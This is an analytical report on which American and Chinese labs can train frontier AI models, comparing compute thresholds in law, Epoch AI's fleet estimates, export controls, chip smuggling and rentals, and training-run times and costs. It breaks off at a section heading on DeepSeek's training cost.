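# Which organisations can train frontier AI models, and how the American and Chinese labs compare

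## What a frontier model is and how to decide who can train one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is at or close to the best available at the time. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. They are large neural networks trained on enormous collections of text, images and code, and they can write, reason, program and operate other software. Training one takes a very large number of specialised chips, a lot of money and researchers with rare experience. Few organisations have all three, and nearly all of those are American or Chinese.

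Observers disagree about how few organisations can train frontier models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), an article in Fortune, calls the frontier largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and contrasts them with dozens of Chinese companies that release competitive models. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, covers five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the lab founded as xAI and now part of SpaceX. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), also from Epoch AI, covers six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. It counts only four leading American labs, leaving out Meta. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026),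 a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven frontier models in May 2026: five American models, one from DeepSeek and one from the French company Mistral.

The lists differ mainly because their makers measured different things. Gul asks who competes for the top position, while Epoch AI's list of five is based on who has the most chips. Epoch AI says it has no formal selection criteria for its wider database of AI companies, but favours those with models near the frontier and those that are commercially important.

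A "lab" here means an organisation, or a unit inside a larger company, that trains its own large AI models. Google DeepMind is a lab, although it is part of Google. Perplexity is not, because it builds its product on other companies' models. Google, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance are platform companies, meaning large technology companies that fund their labs from their other businesses.

### How a lab makes a model

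Researchers first train many small models to compare network designs, data mixtures and training settings, because an error in a full-size run can waste weeks of time on tens of thousands of chips.

The lab then pre-trains the model. It feeds the model a very large body of data, cut into tokens (words, pieces of words, and their counterparts for images), and the model repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), which are the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output, in the direction that would have made the predictions better. The product is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

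Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant, or an agent that carries out long tasks with software tools. The lab trains the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts mathematics or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The lab then tests the model and releases it.

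The final training run is the computation that produces a released model. Research compute includes final runs as well as experiments, training data generation and failed runs. An organisation that could afford only one final run would have to guess how to design it, so the price of a single run understates what a lab needs. Inference, which means running a finished model for users, uses the same kinds of chips and competes with research for them.

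### Compute, chips and weights

Compute is the computing power that a lab uses to develop or run AI. Sexton compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The unit for a training run is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The number of operations in a run of 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

As a rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. The rule counts only active parameters because many current models send each token through only a small part of the network. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on that lab's main models of the year, reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Each token of training data therefore takes about 300 billion operations.

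Labs own or rent many kinds of chip, which perform those operations at different rates. To compare mixed fleets, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same theoretical throughput. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes the H100's rate as 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. B300-equivalents use a newer Nvidia chip as the unit. The conversion ignores differences in memory and networking, which also affect how fast a fleet can train a model.

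Chip-equivalents measure how fast an organisation can compute, and multiplying that rate by running time gives a total in FLOP. If 100,000 H100s ran at a third of their theoretical peak speed, they would complete 10^26 operations in about two and a half weeks.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that most Chinese labs publish their weights, whereas the American leaders have mostly kept theirs private. Open weights make it harder to tell who can train a frontier model, because a developer can alter another lab's model and have a capable product without having pre-trained anything. In March 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, held more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Distillation,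 the training of one model on the outputs of another, causes a similar difficulty because some of the new model's ability comes from another lab's work.

### A line in training compute

Legislators have mostly answered the question with thresholds, which three laws now use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple rule that places more duties on whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity, such as training compute.

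| Law | Training compute | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | more than 10^25 FLOP | the European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities or impact |
| California, SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | the heavier duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act | more than 10^26 operations | the heavier duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue |

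Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as a model with systemic risk. California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the law's compute threshold. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds the law's revenue threshold are "large" frontier developers and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

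The New York State Senate's earlier text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million, and it also covered models distilled from a frontier model. Its amended text drops the cost condition and the distillation clause and adopts California's numbers. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

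Compute is a useful measure partly because a lab knows roughly how much a run will use before it starts, and so whether the law will apply. Compute also tracks ability reasonably well. Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy and points to the link between training compute and benchmark scores. The burden on industry is also narrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out runs of this size, and only once or twice a year, though this assumes that the threshold rises over time.

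None of the three laws raises its threshold automatically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. At that pace the largest runs grow tenfold in about twenty months, enough to go from the European threshold to the American one. Sexton, drawing on Epoch AI's counts, writes that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025 and only a handful had passed 10^26, while projections for 2030 put 357 models above the lower threshold and 239 above the higher. With that many models above them, neither threshold would identify the frontier.

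Article 51 of the EU AI Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10^25. The California Department of Technology explains in *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* that it must recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's definitions.

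A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as labs learn to get the same ability from less compute, because capable models can then fall below it. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that its base model performed on a par with V4-Pro's in DeepSeek's own evaluations, while activating far fewer parameters. By the rule of thumb above, fewer active parameters mean fewer operations per training token. DeepSeek also attributes part of the gain to better data, which a FLOP count does not measure.

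Developers can also reach frontier ability without crossing the compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs. The last method needs no extra training, and no existing legal threshold covers it. Regulators also rely on companies' own reports of their compute and have no independent technical means of verifying them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

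One remedy is to define the frontier relative to other models of the time. Epoch AI's database counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the top five by training compute when it was released. This definition adjusts for growth in compute, but it still misses a lab that reaches the same ability with a smaller training run.

### Closeness to the best models

The alternative is to look at what the models can do. A lab then counts as part of the frontier if it has a short capability lag, meaning that it reaches a level of ability soon after a leading lab does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, sets the limit at twelve months. It also cites pre-training compute, an early basis for deciding which models to regulate, as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong.

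California's Department of Technology must consider, among other criteria, whether a developer can tell in advance that a definition will cover it and whether people outside the company can verify the answer. A developer can tell in advance whether it will cross a compute threshold, but this is hard for outsiders to verify. Anyone with access to two models can compare them to judge closeness, but no lab knows before training how its model will rank or what its rivals will release in the meantime. Closeness is therefore awkward to use in a statute and much better suited to outsiders comparing labs after the fact.

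Sexton counts DeepSeek's V4 among the seven frontier models of May 2026, but it may not be a frontier model under the law of California or New York. Judging by the model's size, DeepSeek would have had to train V4-Pro on about 340 trillion tokens to pass the legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP in pre-training, many times the tens of trillions that developers usually report. Post-training also counts towards the legal total, but it would have to use several times as much compute as pre-training to make up the difference. If this estimate is right, V4-Pro would be near the European threshold, which it would reach with 34 trillion tokens.

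Judging labs by how close their models are to the best ones also has problems. Outsiders can test only what a lab makes available, and Sexton notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to their latest models to selected organisations because of what those models could do in cyberattack and defence. A comparison of public models can therefore understate how far ahead the leaders are. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking and cyber defence, but that figure may not hold for other skills. ByteDance's Seedance is among the most capable video generators, but this does not by itself show that ByteDance can train a frontier model, because a video generator is not a general-purpose model.

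### The means to train the next model

A strong model is evidence of what its developer could do in the past, but the developer may not be able to train the next one, which will probably cost more. The American start-up Inflection AI trained one of the first models above 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2. Epoch AI used its scores, along with those of the original GPT-4, for comparison when searching for other models of that size. In March 2024, four months after Inflection-2's release, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, and the company stopped competing to train frontier models.

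Newcomers are also hard to classify. The Chinese food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and Gul reports that by the end of the month it was among the top three models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models. Popularity there reflects price as well as ability. Even if the model is as good as its ranking suggests, one success doesn't show whether Meituan will keep paying for larger training runs, whether it can get the chips, or how much of the result it could repeat without learning from other labs' models.

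So we should ask directly whether a lab has the compute, money and people to train another frontier model. For Chinese labs, access to compute depends heavily on US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. A lab doesn't have to own the compute it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent it from cloud companies. Google owns an enormous fleet, but its lab can't use all of it because Google rents much of it out or uses it for other business.

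A lab's resources are harder to observe than its models. Labs rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI infers the numbers from electrical power and spending. It calls many of its estimates substantially uncertain, especially those for Meta and Google DeepMind. Large resources also don't guarantee results. Meta is among the five American developers with the most compute, but it is not one of Gul's three contenders or the four labs that Wu and colleagues counted. Gul also mentions that Amazon and Nvidia have put large resources into their own models, but does not count either as a top contender.

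### Record and means

Epoch AI counts a developer as frontier if it has the most compute, or if it has less but is globally competitive in models or technical progress. This definition is sensible for deciding which developers to watch, but too broad for deciding which can train frontier models and keep doing so. It would include both Inflection at the end of 2023 and a rich company that has yet to produce a good model.

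The rest of this report therefore assesses a lab's record and its means separately. The record is the models the lab has released and how they compare with the best of their time. The means are its compute, money and people. The report uses legal thresholds as information about size and a lab's legal duties, but not to decide its grade.

Labs fall into three grades. A leader's latest models are at the top of independent rankings. A near-frontier lab's best model trails the leaders by less than about a year, and the lab has the resources to train the next one. A model builder trains large models of its own but trails by more than that, or has not yet shown that it can keep up. This last grade includes labs with one excellent release but uncertain resources, and labs with vast resources but a weak record, though either kind can move up with its next model.

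The one-year line is a convention and does not mark any change in the technology. It matches the twelve months in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which acknowledges that any single line has problems and that such a definition must be open to change. The list would be shorter with a six-month line and longer with an eighteen-month one. Estimates of the lag are also uncertain by months, so a lab near the line could fall on either side of it.

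## How much computing power each lab has

Outsiders can estimate the number of chips in a large AI fleet from its electricity use, the size of its buildings or its cost, which runs to billions of dollars. Epoch AI has made such estimates for five American labs. The evidence differs by lab. OpenAI published its own power figures, a leaked memo covers Anthropic, and SpaceX had to describe its data centres to investors.

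### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI's computing capacity is the easiest to estimate. The company disclosed that it had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, no other frontier lab has published year-by-year figures like these. 1.9 GW is enough to power about 1.5 million average American homes.

The number of chips that a given amount of power can run depends on how much power each chip needs. Including its share of the server's power, an H100 needs about 1,275 watts, and a GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 1,833 watts. Epoch AI adds roughly 14% for other computing equipment, so a megawatt can run about 690 H100s or about 480 GB200s. A GB200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so 480 GB200s are equivalent to about 1,210 H100s.

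The answer therefore depends on the mix of old and new chips, which Epoch AI has to infer. It assumes that each year's additions to OpenAI's fleet resembled what Nvidia was selling about three months earlier, excluding chips made for China. This gives about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.74 million in total. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the true total is between 1.25 million and 2.19 million.

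Some of that uncertainty comes from OpenAI's wording, because its gigawatt figures could cover the computing equipment alone or whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that they cover only the equipment. If they cover whole buildings, OpenAI had only a little over 1 million H100-equivalents.

OpenAI's spending provides an independent check on the estimate of its computing power. Press reports put its cloud bill for 2025 at about $16 billion. Dividing its rate of spending at the end of the year by the hourly market price of a chip gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the estimate based on electrical power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 384,000 based on power and 506,000 based on spending. Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimates because they describe a particular date, whereas an annual bill has to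 be spread over a year of fast growth.

OpenAI's electricity use roughly tripled each year for two years. Its computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year and about seventeenfold overall, because newer chips do more work per watt.

### Anthropic and SpaceXAI

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had computing power equivalent to 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. The estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at that time. A competitor's figure may be biased, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. About half of that power probably went to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that performs fewer operations per watt than the newest Nvidia chips.

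Data-centre analysis supports a figure of that size. The Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, probably added as many as 200,000, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere.

Spending matches the memo's power figures less closely. Anthropic reportedly paid about 42% as much as OpenAI for cloud compute in 2025, although the memo implies it had about three-quarters as much power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips, or kept its accounts differently. Epoch AI doesn't establish which explanation is right, so the wide interval for Anthropic is justified.

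The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, because nearly all of its compute was in two data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, and SpaceX, now a publicly traded company, has disclosed many of the details. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 30,000 Blackwell chips. Colossus 2 had its first 110,000 GB200s. Together they come to about 554,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI adds about 60,000 for other sites and rented capacity. The main uncertainty is when the next part of Colossus 2 began work, since SpaceX did not give an exact date. Epoch AI estimated this using a model that draws on satellite images.

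### Owned compute and used compute

Google's and Meta's AI labs get only part of their parent company's chips, so each lab's share has to be estimated. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Some had not yet been installed, leaving about 3.4 million in operation. Google has said that around half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and also runs Google's own Gemini models for companies. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind's work accounted for about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. On those assumptions, the lab used 46% of the computing power in operation, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

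Epoch AI acknowledges that those two percentages are weakly supported. Google's spending on shared AI research suggests that DeepMind had about as much research compute as OpenAI, but Google has many other uses for chips, such as advertising and self-driving cars. DeepMind's share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1.7 million were running. Meta uses many of these chips to select the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs has just over half of the running capacity, plus a small amount of rented capacity. Meta has not published this split, so the estimate depends heavily on industry analysts and Meta's statements about its priorities.

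| Lab | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | a share of Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's memo on Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | a share of Meta's fleet |
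| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | company filings and data-centre analysis |

All five figures are estimates. Epoch AI's description of its method gives 635,000 for SpaceXAI, which is well within the interval. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost completely, so it is uncertain which ranked first. Anthropic was almost certainly behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

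The figures cover compute for experiments, training and serving users. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development and half for inference, so it had perhaps 900,000 H100-equivalents for making models.

It is also hard to decide whether a lab's total should include the chips a cloud company uses to run the lab's model for its own customers. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models this way, using chips that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI probably leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total, but it includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic, which pays for them. Leaving them out makes more sense when assessing who can train a frontier model, because the lab may be unable to move those chips from customers to research.

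Even together, these five labs used less than half of the world's AI compute. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably operating at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The compute they didn't use ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems, video generators, scientific software and many other applications. A country can therefore have far more chips than its leading labs use.

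### What changed in 2026

The table is a year old, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, as Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Based on OpenAI's planned spending, Epoch AI expected the company's capacity to more than triple during 2026.

Labs have also begun renting from one another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX's fleet had reached around 1.4 million H100-equivalents by the middle of the year, but only about 1.1 million remained for its own lab, SpaceXAI. Counting all of SpaceX's chips would have overstated SpaceXAI's computing power, because Anthropic was using hundreds of thousands of them. Google later agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips starting in October. SpaceX was still building,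 and Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 alone would reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027.

### The gap between American and Chinese labs

Epoch AI has no comparable table for Chinese labs, but the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published estimates for both countries in December 2026. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, by Pilz and Khan, estimates that the top five American labs average 1.37 million B300-equivalents and the top five Chinese labs average 130,000. This is a ratio of about 10.5, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18.

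A B300 performs about 2.5 times as many operations a second as an H100, so the American average is about 3.4 million H100-equivalents. The average in Epoch AI's table for December 2025 is 1.2 million. If the studies cover the same labs, their average computing power almost tripled in a year, close to the growth in the world's capacity.

Pilz and Khan also compare the two sides in three other ways, and obtain ratios of 11, 8.1 and 6.2.

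Counting chips by the country they are in, regardless of who uses them, gives a ratio of 11 to 1. This count suits a government that wants to know which chips it could control or seize, but it leaves out of China's total any chips that a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data centre.

The ratio of American to Chinese computing power falls to 8.1 to 1 when chips are counted by user, because Chinese users are then credited with the chips they rent abroad. If the American total stayed the same, those chips would add a little over a third to what Chinese users have at home. Counting by user is better for judging labs, since they can train models equally well on rented chips.

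The ratio is 6.2 to 1 by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor. Bandwidth matters most when a model is answering users, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters and often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. China's fleet looks better by this measure partly because of the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. The H20 performs only about 15% as many operations a second as an H100, but its memory is slightly faster. H20s are therefore poor for training but fairly good for serving users.

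Pilz and Khan argue for tighter export controls, but writers with other aims give similar ratios. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses a ratio of 9 to 1 to argue that the United States could slow its AI development without losing its lead. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November, says the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. These figures may draw on some of the same chip counts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

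The gap is much smaller when measured by data-centre power. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) put total capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 GW in the United States and more than 24 GW in China, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. They surveyed over 1,000 Chinese facilities because earlier published estimates for China differed by a factor of fifteen. But their totals cover all data centres, including those that store files or run ordinary websites. Older or less efficient chips also do less computation per gigawatt than Blackwells. China is mainly short of advanced chips, which power figures don't measure.

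### Export controls and the chips China may buy

The United States began restricting exports of certain advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that it could still sell there, including the H20. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the chip. Before the April restriction, Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent in computing power to only about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

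The next dispute was over the H200, an improved H100 from 2024. Blackwell chips outperform it, but the Institute for Progress points out that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented chip clusters in December 2025 still relied mainly on chips of the H200's generation. Access to H200s would therefore give Chinese labs chips that American labs were still using for frontier work.

The Institute for Progress also estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026. It estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide partly because Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process, and nobody knows how much labs will use 4-bit calculations. These ratios cover only one year's new chips,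 whereas the ratios of 6 to 11 above cover whole fleets, which change more slowly.

American rules have since loosened on paper, but in April 2026 Epoch AI was still uncertain how this would affect legal shipments. Demand in China is strong. In October the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost) reported in *史上最大IPO临门，腾讯、阿里、字节抢卡* that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were buying large numbers of an Nvidia graphics card weaker than the company's best data-centre chips. The article connects the purchases to the growing need for inference.

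### Huawei and other Chinese chips

China's own chips do not yet make up the difference. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described China as very close behind in chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman agree that Chinese hardware has improved a great deal, but report that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia.

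Huawei is the main Chinese supplier of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, currently limits its output. Huawei has been using stocks of foreign memory and slower substitutes. With Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. After that, as China makes more memory, the chips' weaker performance becomes the main problem. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030, because export controls keep Huawei from using the most advanced manufacturing processes.

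Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is among China's largest AI data centres. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy for such sites, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for the same electricity.

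Chinese companies also buy from smaller domestic suppliers, mostly for inference. ByteDance planned to buy 50,000 chips from Iluvatar to run its Doubao chatbot, according to a June column in DoNews, *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* (2026). The column describes Chinese chips as playing only a minor part in training, although Meituan has trained a large model on them. In September, the retailer JD.com's cloud business announced that it had built a cluster of 10,000 Chinese chips with the chipmaker Moore Threads and other partners (钛媒体, *京东建十万卡，字节“借”296亿，AI 算力进入「豪赌时刻」*). By comparison, Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-class chips two years earlier.

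### Chips abroad and smuggled chips

Chinese companies can also rent chips they cannot import. American rules generally let them use chips located in other countries, subject to sanctions checks and limits on how the chips are used. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal in which Tencent got access to 15,000 B200s, another Blackwell chip, through a Japanese cloud company. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Many Chinese customers there reserve capacity for five to seven years, so a change in the rules might not affect them quickly.

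Financial filings sometimes reveal these arrangements. When the British cloud company Nscale prepared to list its shares in the United States, its filings did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document named only a significant customer called Spring. Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The Nvidia B200 chips that ByteDance gained access to are in Norway (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*), so a researcher who looked only at ByteDance's own accounts or at data centres in China would have missed them.

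The documented deals account for a small part of the likely total. Tencent's 15,000 chips are equivalent to about 38,000 H100s, and ByteDance's chips in Norway to about 5,000. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the available cloud capacity minus American labs' rentals, and it is far above anything reported. The lower figure is more likely, according to the analysis, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, arrived at about 1 million.

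Smuggling is another large source. Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China and roughly equal to SpaceXAI's whole fleet at the time. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 is well within the range. Public allegations alone add up to nearly 300,000, though courts have not yet ruled on most of them and some chips may never have arrived.

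Epoch AI's figures imply that legal imports and domestic production had given China about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding its central estimate for smuggling brings the total in the country to about 1.9 million, and adding its lower estimate for rentals brings the total available to China to about 2.5 million. Rented chips would add a little over a third to the domestic total, the same proportion that Pilz and Khan's ratios of 11 and 8.1 suggest.

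In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated that China would need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents to train its models and serve their users. A companion article, which tried to count every chip China had obtained by any means, reached nearly the same number, and the two writers had not compared results beforehand. Corvino warns that both estimates could still be wrong in ways that happen to match.

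The legal status of each source also affects how much a lab can depend on it. A lab with H20s in its own data centre can keep using them whatever the United States decides next, but it can use rented chips only as long as the contract and the rules allow. If Congress or the Commerce Department restricted foreign rentals, Chinese labs could lose access to some of their most modern chips, and Chinese chipmakers could not replace them soon.

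### How long a large training run would take

The effect of these differences is easiest to see in the time a lab would need for one large run. DeepSeek has an estimated 35,000 B300-equivalents and OpenAI about 1.8 million. (The OpenAI figure looks like the 1.7 million for December 2025, but the unit is about 2.5 times as large.)

A B300 can in theory perform about 5 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Chips never reach that speed in training, because they wait for data from memory and from one another, and because labs do part of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which takes twice as long. If both fleets achieve 15% of the theoretical 8-bit speed, or 30% of the 16-bit speed, each chip performs 7.5 × 10^14 operations a second. The running time is the total number of operations in the run divided by the number of chips and by this rate.

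| Training run | DeepSeek's whole fleet | OpenAI's whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 44 days | 21 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 441 days | 8.6 days |

If the fleets ran at a third of their 8-bit speed, all of these times would fall by a little more than half, but the ratio between OpenAI and DeepSeek would stay at about 51. That is much larger than the ratio of 10.5 between the American and Chinese averages, because OpenAI is above the American average and DeepSeek has only about a quarter of the Chinese average.

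No lab would use its whole fleet for a single training run. The chips are spread across sites, with slower connections between sites than within them, and most are in use for other work. OpenAI could use a tenth of its fleet to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about nine days, or one of 10^27 FLOP in about twelve weeks, while the rest served users and ran experiments.

DeepSeek would have to stop almost everything else for six weeks to complete the smaller run. If it kept half of its chips for users, the run would take about three months and leave nothing for experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A lab with few chips must test fewer ideas, or test them on smaller models, and a mistake in a full-size run sets it back weeks instead of hours.

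DeepSeek can still train strong models by keeping its runs smaller. At the assumed speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size suggested above for V4-Pro, would take four or five days on its whole fleet. On a quarter of the fleet it would take about eighteen days, leaving the other chips free for experiments and serving users. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy every chip for more than fourteen months, so DeepSeek would need to buy or rent many more chips before it could sensibly attempt one.

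## What it costs and where the money comes from

A lab that is short of chips can often rent more if it has the money. Published figures for the cost of an AI model range from a few million dollars to tens of billions, mostly because they measure different things. The smallest figures cover only the final training run. The research before that run costs several times as much. To stay competitive, a lab must repeat this work for each new model, usually on a larger scale, while paying its staff and serving its users.

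### The price of a final training run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert the size of a run into dollars with this formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the run achieves. The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour, so dividing by it gives the number of chip-hours.

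A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, would cost about $160 million at $2 per H100-hour. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. At 35% utilisation it completes about 1.25 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run needs about 80 million chip-hours.

A utilisation of 35% is optimistic. Denain and Wu allow for 15% to 35% in pre-training, and for rents between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. Within those ranges, the same run could cost from $120 million to about $560 million. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses the chips less fully. Cost is proportional to the size of the run, so at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $16 million and one of 10^27 FLOP costs $1.6 billion.

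These are rental prices, and buying the hardware takes far more money upfront. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that GPT-4's final run used up about $40 million worth of hardware and energy, but that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. Most of its value remained after the run finished. The cost of the hardware and energy used up in the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and the study projected that it would exceed $1 billion for the most expensive run by 2027. An estimate for a single model could be wrong by a factor of three or four, but the trend is more certain because it draws on 45 models.

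Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. At that price, the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would have cost about $72 billion to build, more than four times the company's cloud bill for that year.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

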